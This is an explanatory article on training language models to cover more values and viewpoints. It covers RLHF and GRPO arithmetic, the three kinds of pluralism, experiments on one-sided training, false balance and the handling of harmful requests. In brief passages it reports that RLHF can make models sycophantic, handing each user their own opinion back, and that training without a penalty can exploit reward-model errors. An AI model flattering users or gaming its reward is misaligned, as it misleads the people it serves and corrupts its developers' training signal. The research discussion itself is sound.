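# Value coverage and pluralism as training objectives for language models

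## Background: values, rewards and three meanings of pluralism

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This second stage, post-training, usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One reward has to represent the preferences of very different people. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites studies in which post-training narrowed the views that models express.

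Training for value coverage rewards a language model for expressing more values in its answers. A value here is a broad goal that people use to judge actions, such as security, achievement or care for others. Psychologists, among them Shalom Schwartz, have drawn up lists of such goals, and a developer can check which values on a list an answer expresses. Whether readers on each side of a dispute would find the answer fair depends a good deal on exactly what the developer counts.

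*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an example. A one-sided answer might read, "Yes. Car-free streets are quieter, cleaner and safer, and the city should create more of them." A many-sided answer might read, "Some residents want many more car-free streets, for cleaner air and fewer crashes. Others would agree if delivery vans, ambulances and disabled drivers kept their access. Others want to leave things as they are, because they need a car for work or fear that their shops will lose trade." Both answers are fluent and polite, but a general quality score could easily rank the one-sided answer higher because it is shorter and more definite.

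### How a reward changes a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which answers are better and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. Third, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The third step works with any scoring rule, so developers can train for coverage by replacing the reward model with a program that counts the values or viewpoints in an answer.

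The score normally applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't identify which sentences were responsible for it. The update raises or lowers the probability of all the tokens together.

Developers rarely let the model chase reward freely. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

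Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one draws answers from the current model, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is now than it was under the reference copy, and averages. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight β sets the price of moving: a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. (Dierking and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this weight, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

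*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model learned to score and the language is known to be decent, and it penalizes the model for raising the probability of answers that were unlikely under the reference copy. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

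The penalty does not protect minority views, though. For a given prompt, the best possible model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model argues for car-free streets half the time and against them half the time, and the reward for arguing in favour is higher by a tenth of a point. With β at 1, the split moves to about 52 to 48. With the same reward gap, it is 73 to 27 when β is 0.1 and more than 99 to 1 when β is 0.02. As Dierking and colleagues point out, even small reward gaps drive the probability of every answer except the best-scoring one towards zero as the penalty weakens. A strong penalty is also a problem for anyone who wants balance, because it preserves whatever mix the starting model had. If that model argued for car-free streets nine times in ten, the penalty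 pulls the trained model back towards nine in ten.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Much of the work on coverage rewards uses one particular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained an extra network, about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of G answers, the scoring rule gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and the algorithm computes for each answer an advantage:

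$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probability of any token and adds the KL penalty described above. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and a penalty weight of 0.04.

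GRPO reinforces an answer for covering more positions than the average answer in its group, regardless of how many it covers in total. Suppose that a reward gives one point for each of the three positions on car-free streets that an answer presents, and that four sampled answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the answer with one position less likely and the answer with three more likely, while the two in between get no direct push. If the four answers instead score 1, 1, 1 and 2, the answer with two positions has an advantage of +1.73, compared with 0 in the first group.

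Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the advantages, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. If all the answers in a group cover the same number of positions, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal on that prompt, even if coverage is poor. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes for the method in general. Dividing by the group size minus one, as many statistics packages do, gives ±1.22 in the first example instead of ±1.41.

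Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly differ. A trivial difference between two nearly identical answers can then produce as large an update as the difference between a one-sided answer and a balanced one. A variant called Dr. GRPO therefore only subtracts the mean, but this weakens the signal from prompts where only one sampled answer in the group did well.

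*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) applies GRPO, the algorithm used for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*, to contested questions. The largest part of the reward is the share of perspectives on a prepared list that an answer matches. A high score therefore means something different than it does in mathematics, and its meaning depends on which kind of pluralism the developer has in mind.

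### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separated three things that people mean when they ask for a pluralistic model.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A question whose answer can be conclusively verified needs only that answer. On car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic response presents the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions, and for keeping current access. This approach suits advice, where a model that picks one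 defensible answer may sway the user without good reason. The difficulty is deciding which answers to include. If the developer draws the window too wide, the model creates false balance by giving fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models at the time did this badly.

Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking up a specified viewpoint or set of values when asked. In Wu and Bodhwani's illustration, the user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first. A good response explains that priority and applies it coherently, and need not mention the shopkeepers. The obvious use is customisation, but somebody has to decide which perspectives a user may request, and a perspective defined too broadly ("answer as a rural voter") can produce a stereotype. Dierking and colleagues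 distinguish this ability from the model's default behaviour. In their example, suggesting a recipe with animal products is a fine default, provided that the model switches when told that the user is vegan. A model can lean one way by default and still be fully steerable, so testing only its default answers won't detect a loss of steerability.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical figures, 50 percent of residents favour broad expansion, 30 percent favour exemptions and 20 percent want no change. A model matching that population would give these answers roughly 500, 300 and 200 times if run on the same prompt a thousand times. Researchers want this when they use a model to simulate a population or pilot a survey. It is less attractive in a general assistant, because the assistant would give common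 opinions more often even when they are harmful, and it is hard to say whose distribution it should match.

The choice of population also matters because a model can match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, one of two equally large groups prefers an option 80 percent of the time and the other prefers it 20 percent of the time. A model that gives each group the other's opinions still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

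A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. A model that matches the 50/30/20 split may give each reader only one position, and so fail the Overton test every time. A model that always lays out all three positions passes the Overton test but no longer produces separate answers whose shares can be compared with a survey. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes post-training as a shift from the first behavior to the second. It found that aligned models wrote longer responses that combined material from several of the original model's answers, and that this, together with the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful content, explained much of the apparent drop in diversity. Anyone who reports that a model has become "less diverse" therefore needs to say whether they measured diversity across responses or within each one.

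Rewards for coverage within one response are meant to promote Overton pluralism, which has had the least attention of the three. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic goal and a human population to measure it against. Some papers counted more than once, giving 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

### Coverage and validity

To reward an Overton-pluralistic response, a developer needs a reference set of the viewpoints that a response to a given prompt should include. Wu and Bodhwani define two fractions over this set.

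$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{reference viewpoints that the response presents}}{\text{all reference viewpoints}}$$

$$\text{Validity}=\frac{\text{reference viewpoints that the response presents}}{\text{all viewpoints that the response presents}}$$

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed recall and precision, which come from information retrieval, as measures. With the three positions on car-free streets as the reference set, four possible responses score as follows.

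| Response | Viewpoints presented | Of these, in the reference set | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for broad expansion | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Adds expansion with exemptions | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Adds keeping current access | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broad expansion, exemptions, current access and three fringe claims | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The response that presents six positions has higher coverage than the one that presents two (1.00 versus 0.67), but lower validity (0.50 versus 1.00). The extra viewpoints might include a demand to ban all private cars by next month, or a claim that car-free streets are a plot to confine residents to their neighbourhoods. Adding a viewpoint can never lower coverage, so a reward based on coverage alone does not penalize wrong guesses, and a model that is unsure what the reference set contains does best by listing everything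 it can think of. Including validity in the reward discourages this, because each wrong guess lowers validity.

Both fractions depend on decisions that the formulas leave open. Two passages in different words may present the same viewpoint, so the developer needs a rule for matching meanings and removing duplicates. Someone also has to write the reference set. If its writers all live near a metro station, they may omit the view of a night-shift worker who drives because no train runs at four in the morning, and a response that includes her view will score lower on validity.

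Researchers can also ask people whether a response represents them, rather than matching text. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this with 1,208 people in the United States, 60 questions and eight models, and found average coverage between 0.35 and 0.41. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts their measure to statements meant to bridge political factions. A faction counts as covered if its members' average rating of the statement reaches a threshold. In a toy example with factions of five, four, two and two people, a statement that satisfies the two larger factions scores 0.5, although those factions contain nine of the thirteen people. Counting every faction equally protects small groups, but the score then doesn't reflect how many people hold each view. According to the same paper, longer texts could also inflate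 coverage.

### Values are not viewpoints

The measures so far count viewpoints, meaning positions on a particular question. Value coverage is the same kind of fraction for a list of values. It divides the number of listed values that a response expresses by the number on the list, or by the number relevant to the prompt. A response can cover every viewpoint on a question and still express few of the values, because one value can support opposing viewpoints.

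Many supporters of stricter gun licensing, for example, appeal to security because they expect fewer guns to mean fewer shootings. Many opponents also appeal to security, because they want a gun to defend their home. Suppose the list holds four values (security, care for others, freedom and tradition) and the reference set holds two viewpoints, for and against stricter licensing. One response argues that stricter licensing would keep families safe, protect children, let people go out without fear and leave hunting traditions intact. It expresses all four values and one viewpoint, so its value coverage is 1.00 and its viewpoint coverage is 0.50. Another response reports that supporters expect fewer shootings and that opponents want to protect their homes. It expresses one value and both viewpoints, so its value coverage is 0.25 and its viewpoint coverage is 1.00.

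If these two responses form a GRPO group of two, a reward for value coverage gives the one-sided response an advantage of +1 and the balanced response −1, which trains the model to write the one-sided response. A reward for viewpoint coverage reverses the signs and trains the model to write the balanced one.

Counting both values and viewpoints may still not be enough. A response could cite security as a reason to support gun licensing but only tradition as a reason to oppose it. Both viewpoints and the value of security would be counted, yet many gun owners would say the response left out their main reason for opposing licensing, which is also security. To catch this, a developer has to record which value supports which viewpoint.

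Published work does not always distinguish between measures of Overton pluralism. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that some studies measure how much of an identified set of values a model's output covers, while others measure how far people agree with a model's statement. Scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable. Fu and colleagues used data from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations paired with machine-generated perspectives that people later reviewed. In their training format, each perspective has a name, which may be a value, a right or a duty, and an explanation that ties it to the situation.

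Despite these drawbacks, there are reasons to reward value coverage, and they are mostly practical. A reference set of viewpoints has to be built for every prompt, and building it well means asking people, whereas the same list of values can be used for topics as different as car-free streets and gun control, including questions that nobody has surveyed.

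## Deciding whether and where to train for coverage

A coverage reward is worth adding only if ordinary post-training leaves the model one-sided. This can happen without anyone intending it, because ordinary post-training turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the model gives each answer.

### How a small reward gap becomes a large majority

The size of this effect follows from the objective that training maximises. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, where β is the inverse of the penalty weight, the objective for a single prompt is

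$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Let π* be the model that multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(βr(y)) and then divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})\Big)$$

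Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two models agree. The best model is therefore π* itself. Now take two answers, A and B, where A earns Δ more reward than B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(βΔ). The same effect applies to whole viewpoints. If every answer supporting car-free streets scores at least Δ more than every answer opposing them, training multiplies the odds of a supporting answer by at least exp(βΔ).

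Suppose the starting model is evenly split and β is 10. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and raises the favoured viewpoint from 50 to 88 percent of answers. A gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, and raises it to 99 percent. With a gap of 0.5, a viewpoint that the starting model gave in only 10 percent of answers would rise to 94 percent.

A slim majority among annotators can produce a gap of this size. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the logistic function of the gap between two answers matches the share of annotators who prefer the first. If 55 percent prefer A, the gap in a perfectly fitted reward model is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 10 and an evenly split starting model, that 55–45 majority becomes 88–12 in the model's answers. With β at 1 it would stay at 55–45. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024)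 calls a model "preference matching" if it reproduces the preferences in its reward model, and requires this only for prompts with no single correct answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse onto a few answers to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that effect, and developers have to tune it carefully.

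Rewards have no natural unit, so the strength of a β of 10 depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The formula also describes the best possible model, and real training stops short of it.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested how far this goes in practice using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism versus collectivism, tolerance of uncertainty, achievement versus care and quality of life, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, so a model that can give only one of them has lost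 an acceptable answer.

For each dimension the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, which makes twelve runs. They kept back all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, for testing. They used three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4.
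- RLHF with a learned reward model, on Llama-3.1.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, on GPT-4.1 mini.

At each stage they measured which side the model chose when the prompt named no perspective. They also measured steerability, the share of questions on which the model chose the requested side under both of two opposite instructions, and recognition, the share on which it could tell which action matched each side. The averages for Llama-3.1 on the test questions were as follows.

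| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows either side on request | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side on almost every question, whichever side the instruction named. Results were nearly the same on the work and family questions, although training had included no questions on those topics. The model seems to have learned a general preference, such as one for hierarchy, and applied it to any question involving hierarchy.

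The loss of steerability was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced and 7 as full agreement with the trained side. Training moved the default answers from 4.00 to 6.09. A matching scale measured how well answers followed an instruction to argue the opposite side. Those scores fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model could still argue the opposite side in prose after it had stopped choosing that side from a list. A developer who tests steerability only with multiple-choice questions will overstate the loss.

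In the RLHF runs, the share of questions on which the model chose the trained side by default rose from 52 percent at β = 5 to 69 percent at β = 20 and 92 percent at β = 1,000. The formula helps explain the weak results at low β. The typical reward gap was as small as 0.08 for some dimensions, and at β = 10 a gap that size only slightly more than doubles the odds, which is too little to overturn a strong initial leaning. These runs call for some caution because, at β = 10, the final models put only 13 percent of their probability on the two answer letters. The comparison between the letters therefore covers only a small part of what the models would have written.

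The researchers also reversed the preferred answer on some training questions to imitate disagreement among annotators. When a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, the model still chose the majority's side on 93 percent of questions at β = 1,000, about the same as with unanimous labels. The reward model had learned the majority's preference as a general rule. With a 55–45 split, the model chose the majority's side on 70 percent of questions.

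Steerability in multiple choice also fell faster at higher β, in both RLHF and DPO. In free text, the RLHF models also lost steerability as training went on, but the runs with the weakest penalty did not end lowest. The models scored 5.38 at β = 1,000 and 4.31 at β = 10, so more pressure toward one side does not always reduce a model's ability to argue the other.

#### Why the models stopped following instructions

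A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may have failed to identify the action that side would favor, or it may have identified the action and still not chosen it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred alongside failures to recognize which action matched the perspective. They then trained the post-SFT Llama-3.1 models only to match actions to perspectives. Steerability returned to 95 percent, and the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90 percent of questions.

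This repair takes few resources, but the evidence for why it works is less clear. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may come from that similarity. The default also weakened a great deal in one of the twelve runs, to 35 percent. A second experiment used survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. There, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46 to 31 percent even though recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so failure to recognise the other side can't explain the loss. Recognition training still raised steerability in that experiment, to 66 percent.

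The most useful finding for deciding whether to use a coverage reward is that a model can stay steerable after its default collapses. With DPO at β = 0.5, the default collapsed almost completely, but steerability stayed above 80 percent. If the worry is that users who ask for a collectivist argument can't get one, recognition training may be enough. A coverage reward is for users who don't ask, and who may not know that another serious position exists. Dierking and colleagues instead address the default with stance-distribution matching, which controls how often each position appears across many answers.

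The experiments deliberately used one-sided training, with a single run for each configuration. The results are not an estimate of how narrow commercial models are, because developers usually train on a mixture of goals and some of their annotators may reward balance.

### Longer answers that resemble one another

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compared the base and chat versions of the 2023 model Llama 2 on 434 short controversial questions. The researchers drew five answers per question from each version and asked GPT-4 to label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model answers took one side. The chat model gave far more "both" answers, and its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Its five answers to the same question also shared more vocabulary, with an average overlap of 0.36, compared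 with 0.17 for the base model. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the researchers looked for material in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. Answers with more of this missing material tended to be less helpful.

The two studies measured different things, and their findings are compatible. Dierking and colleagues made the model choose between two actions, so it could not answer "both". Their free-text test allowed a balanced answer, which would score about 4, but scores still moved well away from that. They also trained the model by rewarding one side of each question, whereas Llama 2's chat training aimed at helpful answers in general, and raters may well have liked long answers that considered both sides. Post-training can therefore make individual answers broader or narrower, depending on what it rewards.

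Measures of diversity across answers cannot show whether a model needs training for coverage, because fifty copies of a balanced answer look as uniform as fifty copies of a one-sided one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training and measured how much 16 answers differed in meaning. In the version that learns to reason before answering, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, and the later stages changed little. In the version that answers directly, SFT removed 38 percent and DPO another 23. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93 percent. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78 percent, but its answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the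 contradictions reflected a real spread of opinion or incoherence.

Those results are evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. They are weaker evidence about rewards that reflect human preferences, because Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, such as correct mathematics and code. The training examples for SFT seem to matter a great deal. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two other models, and a developer who wants balanced answers might achieve more by changing those examples than by adding a reward at the end of training.

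*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the similarity to an even earlier stage. Answers to open-ended prompts were already very similar after SFT, before any training on preferences. Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for metaphors about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and its most common metaphor was a river, which appeared in 48 percent of answers. The model did use the sandwich when they repeated that example five to seven times. They conclude that changes after pretraining may not be enough to restore variety. This matters less for coverage rewards, which require one answer with several positions in it rather than fifty different answers. The Llama 2 results suggest that models can already write such an answer.

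Today's training doesn't seem to produce coverage reliably on its own. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on preferences systematically favoured certain positions on subjective questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found low coverage when they asked people whether answers represented them.

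### What instruction tuning does to the other kinds of pluralism

Llama 2 gained broader answers but lost distributional pluralism. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared models with survey respondents, using a distance that is zero when a model gives each answer as often as the respondents do. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, post-training increased the distance from Japanese respondents from 0.40 to 0.55 and from American respondents from 0.37 to 0.53. Their explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs in the data, while post-training has no such requirement. GPT-3 moved closer to people on one personality questionnaire, but the researchers could not confirm that the two versions they compared were the same model before and after post-training.

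In a larger study, *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. To test steerability, they gave each model a description of a task and a few examples, such as one person's answers to a survey, and asked it to predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, the same procedure showed 8 improvements and 2 declines in 24 comparisons. Instruction tuning had therefore made the models worse at using examples to override their prior predictions, rather than worse at using examples in general.

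After instruction tuning, all three models matched the answer distributions less closely on all six datasets of human answers. The only improvement was Llama's, on a synthetic task about random draws from an urn. When asked for a hundred answers to prompts with many valid ones, and given no examples, instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six distinct valid answers.

The pretrained models gave more varied answers, but fewer than 20 percent of those answers were valid when the models had only a description of the task. The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a pretrained model and trains it on some of a collection of more than 90 tasks whose answers vary, many of them built from one person's responses. The remaining tasks were kept for testing. The resulting models matched human distributions better than the pretrained ones in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one,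 and more than 60 percent of their answers were valid without examples. They still did worse than instruction-tuned models on general capability tests. Sorensen (2025) writes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that the method was motivated by a trade-off in pretrained models, which are better at steering and matching distributions but follow instructions poorly.

A coverage reward would not directly repair either of these losses, and it could worsen the match to human distributions by merging all the positions into one answer.

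### Which prompts should get a many-sided answer

A coverage reward follows the same arithmetic as any other reward. Suppose a model presents all three positions on car-free streets in one answer out of five, and only one position in the rest. If the reward is the share of positions covered, the balanced answer earns 1.00 and the others earn 0.33. With β at 10, the optimal model would give the balanced answer more than 99 percent of the time. That is good for questions about car-free streets, but listing sides would be unhelpful when someone asks when the Berlin Wall opened. The preferences that Dierking and colleagues trained spread to topics outside the training data, and a habit of listing sides could plausibly spread too. The choice of training prompts therefore also affects how the model answers other prompts.

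#### Settled facts and false balance

Sorensen and colleagues propose counting an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or substantial public support. They also count an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it.

If public support alone were enough to make an answer reasonable, it would be reasonable to deny that greenhouse gas emissions have warmed the planet, since a significant part of some populations denies it despite conclusive evidence. A workable rule is to check first whether the evidence settles the question, and to consider popularity only if it doesn't.

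*DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark for fallacious arguments written by language models, sorts 80 claims into factually true, consensus opinion, genuinely contested and factually false, a finer scheme that a developer could borrow. Coverage clearly suits the contested claims. Consensus opinions are harder to handle. Giving the few dissenters equal space would mislead readers about how common their view is, but a consensus can be wrong, and a model that never mentions dissent makes the error harder to notice. A sentence that reports the dissent and how rare it is would probably serve most readers.

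Many prompts mix settled facts with contested questions. The answer to "Should our country tax carbon?" depends on a settled fact about emissions and on an open question about who should bear the cost. Labelling the whole prompt as contested could train the model to dispute the science, while a settled label would suppress a legitimate political argument. The reference set should include only positions on the tax that accept the science.

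Some coverage of false claims can be useful. A person who has heard that vaccines cause autism may want to know where the idea came from, and an answer that explains the belief and says why it is wrong is more helpful than a bare denial. But a program that counts viewpoints may give the same credit for endorsing a false claim as for explaining it. It may also give a sentence on an isolated sceptic's view as much credit as a sentence on the view of an entire field of research. For example, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* includes a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a "both" answer would count as greater pluralism.

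It seems better to include settled questions in the training set, each with a single reference answer, than to leave them out. Leaving them out would avoid rewarding false balance on those questions, but the training set would then have no examples where one answer is enough. If they are included, an answer that adds two fringe theories to the correct fact would keep a coverage of 1.00, but its validity would fall to 0.33, so a reward that includes validity would favour giving the correct fact alone.

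A single judge model is a poor choice for sorting the prompts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a report from the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models disagreed on 63 percent of 1,000 user-submitted claims. The disagreement rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower, because people tend to submit claims they are unsure about. A developer could accept a label when several models agree on it and send the remaining prompts to human reviewers.

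#### Disputed facts

Some questions look factual but have more than one legitimate answer. Two governments may claim the same island, for instance, or two archives may give different birth years for the same composer. Fane and Surdeanu (*Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, ICML 2026) collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the public database connected to Wikipedia, and tested four models. None reliably acknowledged that a dispute existed, and letting the models reason before answering hurt more than it helped. Pan, Lu and colleagues (*Blind Men and the Elephant*, 2026) built a similar test of 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which source documents disagree.

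The case for coverage is strong on disputed questions, because a single confident answer favors one side and hides the disagreement. A user who asks which country a disputed island belongs to may never suspect that the answer depends on which authority the model follows.

A recorded disagreement isn't always a reasonable one. An archive may have copied a date wrongly, or a source may be out of date. Rewarding the model for repeating every discrepancy would fill its answers with such errors. The reference set should therefore contain only accounts that remain credible after their sources are checked, and the answer should say who holds each one.

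A list of values is also of little use for factual disputes. Two conflicting birth years for a composer express no values, and supporters of both governments may appeal to the same values of security and national tradition. So a developer who wants models to acknowledge factual disputes has to reward viewpoint coverage.

#### Harmful requests

Post-training is meant to narrow the model's responses to requests for help causing harm. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the developer wants the exp(βΔ) factor to raise the odds of a refusal as high as possible, and there is no missing perspective to restore. Training for coverage on such prompts could reward the model for including the answer that safety training is supposed to remove. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by letting developers restrict what counts as a reasonable answer on grounds such as safety.

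Excluding every prompt that mentions something dangerous would go too far, because it would remove political questions with serious positions on several sides, such as whether the state should legalise heroin or whether a country should keep nuclear weapons. People who live with the consequences of these policies have a particular interest in a fair account. The useful distinction is between requests for help with a harmful act and questions about what to think of a harmful subject, and a simple keyword filter will confuse the two.

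Some cases remain difficult even with that distinction. Many people may oppose a minority's right to live in a country, and popularity alone would put their position in the reference set. A developer can exclude the position as a threat to others' basic rights, or include it with a clear account of whom it would harm. Excluding it may make the model seem evasive to people who hold the view, while including it gives the view a platform. No coverage formula can make this decision, so the developer should write down its rule where others can dispute it.

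#### Users who want a decision

Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers. A reward based on user ratings may therefore discourage balanced answers, and a separate coverage term could offset that. The benefit is greatest when the user is forming an opinion or making a choice that depends on personal values, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. A confident recommendation could lead the user to decide before thinking about what the parent wants.

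A person who asks which of two train connections to take doesn't need a survey of perspectives, and neither does someone who has explained their priorities and wants them applied. A user who has said that cost matters most needs steerable pluralism, and a coverage reward would penalize the model for following that priority.

An answer can recommend something and also say what would change the recommendation. For example, "Choose the care home if your father needs help at night, but if he values staying in his own house above everything else, look at live-in care first" gives a decision and shows the reader two values at stake. The reward for such an answer depends on whether the labelling program counts a value that appears in only half a sentence. If it doesn't, training will push the model toward longer answers that make no recommendation.

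Training only on neutral questions would miss a problem that arises with users who have already made up their minds. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF encourages models to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model that looks pluralistic across a population can still give each person only their own opinion back. It reports signs of this in two leading models when users pressed them. A developer can add conversations in which the user has taken a side and pushes back, and reward the model for continuing to acknowledge the other positions. But when the user only wants help writing a speech for their side, the model should write it.

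## Using Schwartz's values as the vocabulary

After choosing the prompts, a developer needs a list of values to look for in the answers when computing the reward. Researchers commonly take this list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten basic values and arranges them by how easily people can pursue them together. He developed the theory to explain what people care about and how they act, long before researchers used it to score text.

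### Ten values in a circle

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Security and independence are values under this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

Earlier researchers had mostly collected values wherever they found them. Milton Rokeach, for example, compiled 36 values from the literature, interviews in Michigan, and words for personality traits. Schwartz instead started from three things every society has to manage: people's bodily needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. He derived hedonism from bodily needs alone, tradition from the survival of groups alone, and security from all three. In his account, universalism emerges only when people meet outsiders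 and notice that natural resources are scarce.

The theory also predicts which values conflict and which are compatible. Someone who spends every evening working towards a promotion has less time for a friend in trouble, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Following inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both involve behaving in ways one's close group approves of. The ten values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

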